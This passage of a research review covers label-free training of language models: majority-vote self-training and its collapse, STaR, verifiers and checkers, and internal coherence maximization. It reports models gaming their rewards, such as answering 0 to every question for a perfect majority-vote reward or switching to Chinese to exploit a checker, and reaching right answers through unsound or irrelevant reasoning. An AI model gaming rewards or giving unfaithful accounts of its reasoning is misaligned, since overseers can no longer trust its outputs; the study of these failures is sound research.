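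Some models don't improve even at first. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting gave lasting gains only to models with extra maths training. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report results for six models that read images. Majority voting lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's score on visual maths problems from 12.8% to 9.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 53.0% to 51.7%, while the other four models gained between 0.4 and 2 points. All six did better when a frozen copy of the starting model also graded each response. The copy can share the model's mistakes, but it doesn't become more confident in them as training goes on.

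### One question at a time

To test whether training corrects answers or only makes the model more confident in them, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability of a response, not a majority vote. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

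With the majority reward and 600 steps in every run, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Repeating the runs with 32 and 512 problems three times gave the same outcomes. With a batch of 32, the smallest run used every problem 600 times and the 512-problem run used each about 38 times, so repeating the same questions can't have caused the collapse.

Even training on wrong answers sometimes helped. The team picked 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong and often had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the votes matched the true answer, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved.

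A second test of this kind is less convincing. Training on any one of six problems whose high-reward responses were mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. But those two were the same ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its high-reward responses to them were already mostly right. The test doesn't show how often training on wrong answers helps with problems in general.

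### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues explain such results by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each training step adds up the weight changes from all the questions in the batch and applies the total. On the Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong votes matter mainly when many of them push the weights in the same direction.

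When the majority is right, the majority reward and the true reward are identical, so only questions with wrong majorities can make the two updates differ. The updates from 100 such questions add up to about ten times the size of one if their directions are unrelated, because the total grows with the square root of their number, and to 100 times if they all point the same way. Updates based on true answers share a direction, which dominates once a batch has more than a few dozen questions.

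The team tested this by flipping some of the rewards based on true answers and comparing the resulting update with the original. They either flipped rewards at random or penalised the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the cosine between the two updates, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the new update points away from the original. Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

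| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors did not measurably change the direction, but the same number of errors with a common cause reversed it. Errors from majority voting behaved like random ones, with a cosine of 0.997. Confidence-based rewards did slightly worse, with a cosine of 0.975 when rewarding the answer with the highest total self-certainty and 0.90 when rewarding each response for its own self-certainty. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference for confident responses on every question, which adds its own shared component to the direction.

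This is a problem for strict confidence filters. In the earlier example with 1,000 predictions, filtering reduced the number of errors, but most of the remaining errors were systematic, and systematic errors are the least likely to cancel in training. The measurements come only from maths, where models tend to make different mistakes on different problems. The authors expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions.

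Training results support the account but also show its limits. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples alone would produce. But on all 500 problems, majority accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points with true answers. Majority-vote training mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

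The account fits He and colleagues' run on 32 wrong majority answers fairly well, since the errors came from many different problems. It can't explain gains from training on a single problem, because there are no other problems to outweigh the error. Some of the gain may also have little to do with the answers. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models, which both teams trained, can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. He and colleagues cite work that attributes early gains to learning the expected output format.

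### Why many questions collapse together

Unrelated errors may cancel in each step, but a small shared bias can still grow over hundreds of steps. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses this to explain why collapse needs many questions. In Ding's mathematical model, every question has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects every question and λ is the strength of that effect. In a language model, v could stand for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. With N questions and a learning rate of η, the average change in zᵢ per step is

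(η/N) × F(zᵢ) + η × λ² × (average of F over all questions)

F measures how strongly the majority reward pushes the model toward the answer it already gives more often. With three responses per question, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the model answers +.

The first term makes the model more confident in its own answer to each question. It shrinks as N grows, because training spreads its steps over more questions. The second term moves all the answers together and doesn't shrink, because every question contributes to v. If half the questions lean toward + and half toward −, their contributions to v cancel, but sampling noise soon creates a slight imbalance. This imbalance grows while the model's probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79, then fades once the model is more confident than that on each question.

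The outcome therefore depends on whether the model settles the individual questions before the shared bias takes over, and a larger training set gives the bias more time to grow. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer, the threshold for collapse was about 536 questions. In runs that collapsed, the majority reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model gave every question the same answer. He et al. saw collapse at similar numbers of problems, but Ding chose the value of λ, so the match is not evidence for the theory.

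Better evidence comes from Ding's experiments with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version, designed so that no shared push could move all its answers together, never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared push, collapse returned, and with a strong enough push nearly every run failed.

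The theory was worse at predicting which runs would fail. Its best predictions, based on measurements taken before training, were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory classed as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping + and − equally common overall. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

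Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with this theory. They found that errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but they tracked only nine steps. A small shared component in the errors could be harmless over 20 steps and serious over 1,000.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also attributes the failure to shared parameters, but argues that majority voting inevitably drives a model to give one answer for all inputs. The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, which is some evidence that this collapse isn't inevitable, though longer runs might still collapse. The paper proposes leaving the text of the final answer out of the weight update, so that the reward can change only the reasoning before it. The model then can't raise its reward just by making one answer more likely for every problem, but it can still learn reasoning that leads to a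 wrong majority answer.

### A model that answered 0

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed completely after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model could work out the right result in its reasoning and still give 0 as its final answer.

A model that answers 0 to every question earns a perfect majority-vote reward, since the majority answer is then 0 and every response matches it. Always answering 0 is also much easier to learn than physics or chemistry, because the same change to the weights raises the reward on every question.

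A model may keep its underlying knowledge after such a collapse. *Co-rewarding* reports that a model that collapsed during majority-vote training on maths scored about the same as before on programming and general knowledge tests. It had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the box used for final answers to maths problems, and the other tests don't use that box. Models trained to maximise confidence or minimise entropy got worse on the other tests as well.

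A team without an answer key could easily notice a model that always answers 0. It would be much harder to notice the earlier stage, when answers still vary from question to question but the model has become certain of its wrong majority answers, because agreement rises whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

### How training differs from prompting

| | Demonstrations in the prompt | Training on the answers |
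|---|---|---|
| Where an error persists | In prompts that contain it and in answers produced from them | In the weights, where it can affect any later question |
| Typical amount of data | 4 to 2,000 demonstrations | Thousands of questions with several responses each |
| Number of rounds | Usually one or two | Often hundreds of updates |
| How to undo it | Delete the demonstrations and the answers that depended on them | Restore an earlier copy of the weights |

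The number of rounds may be the most important difference. Each round of prompting starts with the same weights, and the demonstrations can shift the model's answers only as far as a prompt can. In training, each round starts with weights that earlier rounds have changed, so small increases in the odds of a wrong answer can add up over hundreds of updates. Prompting could also entrench errors if it ran for many more rounds, as happened over thousands of tasks with the agents that reused their own work.

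More data has mixed effects. Unrelated errors can cancel out across a batch of several hundred questions, which can't happen in a prompt with eight demonstrations. But more questions also give a shared bias more time to grow. For example, some of Shrivastava and colleagues' larger fine-tuning runs collapsed.

One way to break the feedback is to take all the votes from the original model and never update them. However, Wilson and colleagues found that these fixed votes, though nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, gave far less of the improvement that true answers would have given.

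Restoring saved weights removes all the effects of training, good and bad. There is no simple way to remove only the wrong answers, because each update combines the effects of many questions. Continuing to train doesn't reliably help either. Common versions of the majority reward compare each response with the average for its question, so when all responses agree, they all get the same score and training on them doesn't move the model toward a different answer.

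Training that encourages variety can help a collapsed model recover, but recovery takes stronger encouragement than prevention. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gradually changed the strength of this encouragement while training on 64 multiple-choice questions. In one collapsed run, the model preferred the same letter on every question and was right 12% of the time. Collapsed models recovered only at settings higher than the last one that had worked before the collapse.

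## STaR: keeping answers that match a known solution

Majority voting favors a common answer whether or not it is right, because every vote comes from the model itself. Checking answers against a list of correct ones avoids this problem. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a language model writes its own training examples. The method needs the final answer to every question but only about ten examples of written reasoning.

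### The procedure

1. Put each question to the model after the worked examples, and have it write reasoning and an answer.
2. Keep the response if its final answer matches the known one.
3. If it doesn't match, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again. Keep the new response if it reaches that answer, and remove the hint from the stored example. The team calls this step rationalization.
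4. Fine-tune the original model on all the kept responses.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops rising.

Step 4 starts from the original model each time to limit overfitting. The model also writes new responses in every round, so a bad example from one round affects the next only through what the fine-tuned model writes.

In an invented example, a model is asked for 47 + 38. If it writes "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; answer 85", the answer matches the known solution, so STaR keeps the response. If it forgets the carry and answers 75, STaR discards the response and prompts the model again with 85 as a hint. The hint makes the model more likely to include the carry, and if it does, the training set gains a correct solution to a problem the model had failed. But the model might instead write "7 + 8 = 15, write 5; 4 + 3 = 8; answer 85". That answer also matches,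 so STaR would train the model on the false sum 4 + 3 = 8.

### Results in 2022 and on newer models

Zelikman and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right with worked examples alone. One round of STaR with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning.

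The team also tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on the maths problems in GSM8K.

| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, examples without reasoning in the prompt | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, examples with reasoning in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
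| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), examples with reasoning in the prompt | 55.6% | not reported |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | not reported |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a GPT-3 model about 30 times as large. The comparison slightly favours STaR, because the team reported STaR's best result across rounds. On GSM8K, the version with hints scored 0.6 points higher than the version without them, but it also ran for ten more rounds, so the gain may not come from the hints.

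Gains on newer models are smaller. *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds of STaR on competition maths problems with six Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The largest model, Qwen-3-8B, improved from 45.9% to 49.5%, but Qwen-3-1.7B fell from 41.4% to 38.2%. The three Llama models changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### An answer key instead of a confidence score

Unlike a confidence filter, STaR needs a known correct answer for every question but no confidence score. If a model answers 75 to 47 + 38 in all 50 attempts, its agreement score is perfect, but STaR rejects the answer because the correct sum is 85. STaR also keeps a correct answer even if the model assigns it a low probability.

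Confidence still has some influence on which answers STaR keeps. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, so the responses kept without hints were mostly those in which GPT-J was already confident. Sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 to find more correct answers produced worse models, because more of those answers came with bad reasoning. They also suggested using majority answers as the answer key when a dataset has only questions, which is close to what Huang and colleagues did with PaLM later that year.

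Training with STaR can also change a model's confidence scores. In Yeom and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3-4B's scores became better for ranking answers (AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.765) but less accurate as probabilities (expected calibration error rose from 0.093 to 0.273). Yeom and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to training only on correct responses, but calibration error changed by less than 0.03 on the other five models, rising for some and falling for others.

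### The price of replacing the key with confidence

Reinforced in-context learning (Reinforced ICL) uses the same answer-key filter to choose demonstrations. Gu and colleagues compared it with their confidence filter on GPT-4o-mini.

| Task | Confidence filter | Answer key | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4% | 54.5% | 12.1 |
| Maths (LiveBench) | 40.8% | 42.6% | 1.9 |
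| Ordering seven objects | 90% | 93% | 3 |
| Geometric shapes | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Dates | 79% | 89% | 10 |

Using confidence instead of the answer key lowered scores by 5.4 points on average, mostly on science and dates. These tests are small, and the gap in science is only 12 questions out of 99.

The real gap may be larger. The confidence column appears to use whichever of three confidence scores did best on each task, and choosing that score requires labels. The 79% for dates is also the doubtful figure mentioned earlier. If the paper's other value, 42%, is correct, the average gap would be 12.8 points.

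The answer keys were short because the pools contained only 99 to 218 questions. For a single task of this size, writing a key may be easier than compensating for the lack of one. Writing one is harder when the questions need specialists, as in GPQA, or when nobody knows the answers.

Gu and colleagues treat the answer-key result as an upper bound on what a confidence filter could achieve, but demonstrations chosen in other ways can do better. In *From Observation to Intervention*, a filter that tested the reasoning as well as the answer beat an answer key on date questions.

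### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

STaR checks only whether the final answer matches the known solution. One question in CommonsenseQA asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home. A model trained with STaR gave the right answer, but with reasoning that doesn't support it: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree".

The problem is worst when guessing often succeeds, as on True/False questions. Zelikman and colleagues called filtering out bad reasoning in such cases an open problem. Still, STaR seemed to improve reasoning somewhat. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, 20 crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later reasoning above the earlier.

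Harder questions leave less room for guessing, but models still reach right answers through unsound reasoning. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for correct final answers. Annotators then examined its solutions and counted 131 flaws in those with right answers. The most common flaw was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero, which accounted for 34 cases. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared without any valid derivation, which the team calls a miracle step.

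Memorised answers may explain some of the miracle steps. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws.

Mang and colleagues also gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 maths competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which solutions were sound, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human experts. The model produced at least one sound solution for 26.7% of the problems. Counting only whether the final answer was right would have raised that figure by about 31 percentage points. With so many attempts, a model has many chances to reach the right answer by luck, and the gap was smaller with fewer attempts.

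Stronger models from 2025 also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The team tested them on 32 questions for which every right answer from the smaller model had come with flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, because these were chosen to expose the problem.

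Mang and colleagues trained a second version of the model with a reward that covered the reasoning as well as the answer, scoring each solution against criteria written for that problem. The share of problems with a sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the results, though a manual check found no bias toward the new model. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine an answer key with a model that scores individual steps, and also report better answers and reasoning.

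Reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer that follows it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting off a model's reasoning at different points and checking whether the probability of its final answer changed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct answers on 40 tasks, and on 19 of them the model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning. On tasks where the answers depended very little on the reasoning after training, a model trained to answer directly usually did about as well or better.

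### Questions the model never solves

In STaR, the model learns nothing from a question it fails both with and without the hint. On GSM8K, the final training set covered only 28.7% of the questions, and hints contributed 0.5 percentage points of that. On arithmetic without hints, GPT-J had to do well on sums of one length before it made much progress on the next length.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, now a standard way to train reasoning models, has a similar weakness. Like STaR, it compares a response with a known answer or runs some other automatic check. A common version, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and gives each one the weight

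(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight responses are right, the right ones have a weight of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO therefore also learns from wrong attempts, unlike STaR. But if all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, so the question contributes nothing.

Easier questions can help training get started. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that when a model started with no successes on a graph-search task, more elaborate training algorithms failed, but adding easy versions of the task consistently worked.

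Supplying part of the solution can help too. In a simulation from *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems but stayed at 0% on hard ones. A version that showed the model reasoning from an outside source reached 99.5% on the hard problems, while accepting an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. So few were enough because the same difficult decisions recurred across the simulated problems, which may not be true of real ones.

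Hints like STaR's are still in use. *SkillFactory* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the correct answers to questions it couldn't solve, told it not to mention them, and discarded any response containing the word "hint". This hides the hint but doesn't show that the reasoning would have led to the answer without it.

### Errors in the key and in the matching

The answer key can be wrong or ambiguous. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, but the key accepts only the train station. A model trained with STaR argued for the airport and then answered "train station". The model had seen some hints during training, and Zelikman and colleagues think it had learned that the final answer always matches the hint.

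*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. One found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. The same study also replaced correct answers in the answer key with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. This suggests that a few confident mistakes in an otherwise correct key do limited harm.

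Even with a correct answer key, a checking program can also reject right answers, for example if it doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were in fact correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compares programs that check maths answers by testing them on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. One program gave no verdict on 12.7% of these but made no mistakes on the rest, while another gave a verdict on all of them and wrongly rejected 4.8%.

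In STaR, a wrong rejection mainly wastes a good example. But over a long training run, the model can adapt to the program's faults. In one experiment in the survey, the program rejected answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

### Checks that work without an answer key

A team without an answer key can still use checks that don't rely on the model's confidence. Yang, Fu and colleagues argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A check is therefore most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer.

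Running code is a fairly independent check if people wrote the tests, but it can still miss errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests for a set of short programming tasks accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of these were wrong. If the model also writes the tests, the tests can repeat its mistakes. For example, a model that treats 1900 as a leap year may write a program that returns True for 1900 and a test that expects True.

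Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof, so they reject an invalid argument even when the model is confident in it. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question, so a mistranslation can go undetected. If the same model translates the question and answers it, the same misreading can affect both.

A proof checker can make majority voting much more reliable. JURY-RL, a method in the survey, uses the proof checker Lean to verify the majority answer during training. One of the three models tested averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks when trained this way and 35.56 when trained with true answers. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed the method's checks were right.

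V-STaR, a 2024 extension of STaR that Yeom and colleagues describe, trains a separate model, called a verifier, to recognise right answers. The verifier learns from both correct and incorrect solutions. Labelling them requires an answer key for the training questions, but the verifier can then judge solutions to new questions.

How much a verifier helps depends on how often the answers are right to begin with. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that, as a verifier, accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a share a of all answers is right, the share of right answers among those it accepts is

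0.838a / (0.838a + 0.336(1 − a))

At those error rates, the verifier would raise accuracy from 70% to 85%, but from 30% to only 52%. Verifiers can also favour easy questions, much as a confidence filter does. One verifier in the survey rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught also fell from 68% to 17% when stronger models wrote them.

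A model's judgment of its own answers is the least independent check. It works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with an equation, where the model can substitute its solution back in. He et al. report preliminary evidence that training on such self-checks kept improving a model without the collapse they saw with majority voting. But checking whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon requires the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that gets the answer wrong is likely to repeat the mistake when it checks.

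Asking other models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, a standard formula gives

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges, a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to reduce them to two.

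A team can also combine a weak check with voting, or get correct answers to only some of the questions. In one study in the survey, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a check accepted were correct. Using the check to discard answers made results worse, but giving the answers it accepted more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test set. In another study, having correct answers to 20% of the problems kept majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

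## When the most confident answer is a widely shared mistake

An answer key or a proof checker can reject an answer that a model gives with full confidence. But people most want models to label data where no such check exists, and those may be the tasks on which selecting confident answers is least safe. Shrivastava and colleagues raise this worry briefly, warning that simple label-free methods may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

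1. The model learned from text that people wrote.
2. Some false beliefs are common in that text, and people state them consistently.
3. The model can therefore be highly confident in those beliefs.
4. People who share a false belief can't recognise it as an error in the model's answers.

If all four conditions hold for a task, the false answers pass the confidence filter, become demonstrations and stay in the prompt. Filtering against an answer key wouldn't help either if the people who wrote the key made the same mistake.

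### Objections to the premises

A base model can give more accurate answers than the people who wrote its training text, because it combines clues from many sources. The Llama model that predicted the gender of blog authors did much better than the human annotators. Training on maths or code with automatic checks also gives a model feedback that doesn't depend on what people believe.

Common false beliefs may be less consistent than they seem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a search for consistent answers could settle on a conspiracy theory. It argues that most such theories contradict other text the model has learned from, which makes them improbable as a whole, and that better reasoning exposes more of the contradictions. It leaves open whether this is enough to identify the right set of beliefs. One of its examples is the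 moral defence of slavery, which it says people recognised as wrong because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But that conflict became visible only once the idea had spread, and a model trained on earlier text might not have found it.

The premise about high confidence is the weakest. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the most confident quarter of Llama's zero-shot answers was more accurate than average. If misconceptions had dominated that quarter, it would have been less accurate. Models may also represent truths that their answers don't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) notes earlier findings that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, tend to be more accurate on factual questions than the model's outputs. However, a filter based on output probabilities can't use that extra knowledge.

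TruthfulQA is also a favourable case, because someone had to know the beliefs were false to write the test. The web contains many corrections of the Great Wall story that a model can learn from. A mistake that nobody has noticed has no corrections in the training text, and no benchmark can test for it.

People can sometimes catch these errors, because a belief is rarely universal. Specialists may know better, and a measurement or a later event may settle the question. A repeated error is also easier to find than scattered ones, as in the example with 1,000 predictions, but only if the reviewer can recognize it as an error. A team with such reviewers could label some of the questions and would have less need for the method. The premise that people can't catch the errors therefore holds best for the tasks that unsupervised elicitation is meant for.

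The argument shows that selecting demonstrations by confidence can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Nobody can count undiscovered mistakes, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tasks with known answers but also a tempting wrong rule.

### Internal coherence maximization

One response is to stop trusting single confident answers and judge a whole set of labels together. Wen and colleagues do this with internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method whose components Shrivastava's team tested separately. It searches for labels that predict one another and don't contradict one another, using the score

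U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other examples with their labels) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model can easily predict each label from all the other labelled examples in its prompt. The weight α usually starts at 50. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can drift toward giving every example the same label, which also makes each label easy to predict. This almost always happened on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA.

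Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search improves one set step by step:

1. Label eight examples at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
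4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search, so that bad changes become rarer.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Unlike a confidence filter, ICM also labels the hard examples, and it can revise its early labels. When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. For large datasets, however, Wen's team used a faster version that resolves each contradiction in favour of the model's most confident label, so one confident mistake can override several correct labels.

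The team fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources.

| Task | ICM labels | Human or dataset labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judging solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca, judging replies | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On Alpaca, the human labels came from one annotator per example, while the test labels were the majority view of four annotators. The leak in the consistency rule may have inflated the TruthfulQA result.

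Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM. They then used its scores in reinforcement learning to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants, so the results measure agreement with that model, not accuracy on questions that people get wrong.

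### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and they labeled that poem as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not treat mentioning the sun as a mark of a good poem. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can only elicit concepts that are salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the examples.

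With a shared mistake, the prompt may clearly ask for the truth and the model may even have a concept of truth, but popular belief is more prominent. The search can then find a coherent set of labels for popular belief instead of truth. This problem differs from the preference for the sun, which no label-free method could have guessed because it was arbitrary and the prompt didn't mention it.

### Difficulties in reproducing the results

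Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on two of the datasets and could not reproduce the results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Wen's team confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers reported similar problems.

ICM is also slow. Each step has to recompute the probability of every label so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four H200 chips. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

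It is also unclear which part of ICM produces the gains. In the discussion under Wen and colleagues' announcement, a researcher mentoring follow-up experiments became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential. Another commenter replicating the work thought the consistency rule mattered much more. This view fits the finding that bootstrapping with a consistency rule recovered most of the benefit of correct labels.

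Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had more success with ICM in a later study, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They ran it on six models and four datasets, repeating each search from several random starts and keeping the labels with the highest score. Feng also worked on the original paper, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The datasets were also different.

### Why coherent labels can be false

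Suppose a dataset contains three related claims: that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, that at least one human-made structure is, and that the Great Wall is the only one. All three are false. Suppose also that, for each claim, the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 when the other two are labeled True, and gives "False" a probability of 0.8 when the other two are labeled False.

| Labels for the three claims | Sum of log-probabilities | Contradictions |
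|---|---|---|
| All True | 3 × log 0.9 = −0.32 | none |
| All False | 3 × log 0.8 = −0.67 | none |

ICM chooses the first row, in which every label is wrong. Correcting one label at a time wouldn't fix this, because once all three labels are True, the search re-evaluates each claim given the other two and proposes True again.

Mahbub and colleagues' experiments show the same thing with real data, although they weren't designed to. Their prompts asked how Democrats, Republicans or Independents would answer a survey of American attitudes, instead of asking for the truth, and ICM searched for labels that fitted the named group. With these labels in its demonstrations, the model predicted the groups' answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% with the real survey answers. The same search can therefore find different coherent sets of labels for groups that disagree. If the groups disagree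 about a fact, at least one set contains a false answer, and we can't tell which from their coherence.

Mahbub and colleagues also randomly changed some of the ICM labels, keeping their accuracy the same but making them less coherent. Test accuracy fell by about eight points on each of two opinion surveys. If coherent labels steer a model more effectively than equally accurate incoherent ones, coherent mistakes should also do more damage than scattered ones. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of coherence, though, because the model may rate the random errors as very unlikely, whereas it rates ICM's own errors as plausible.

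Some evidence suggests that checking for coherence can expose falsehoods. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to maths problems and convincing but incorrect ones. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them individually. But they fitted less well with solutions to related problems, and a score based on that fit separated the two kinds better. Qiu's team explains that a deceptive solution has to leave out true statements that would expose it. A false belief that is sincere and widespread is harder to expose, because people have already written many texts that support it.

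The same paper's mathematical guarantee for methods that favour coherent answers offers little protection here. It requires some labelled examples, and it gets weaker as the model assigns a lower probability to the full set of true labels. That probability is low when the model confidently repeats a common human mistake.

### Features that stand out more than truth

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on tasks with a tempting wrong rule. They compared probes with several kinds of prompting, including bootstrapping, on Llama 3.1 base models. One well-known probe, contrast-consistent search, searches for a direction in the model's activations that gives confident and opposite scores to "this claim is true" and "this claim is false".

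In the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The researchers added a line in which an unsure user said that a professor had given a certain answer. That answer matched one of the two solutions at random, so the line held no information about which was right. Adding it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

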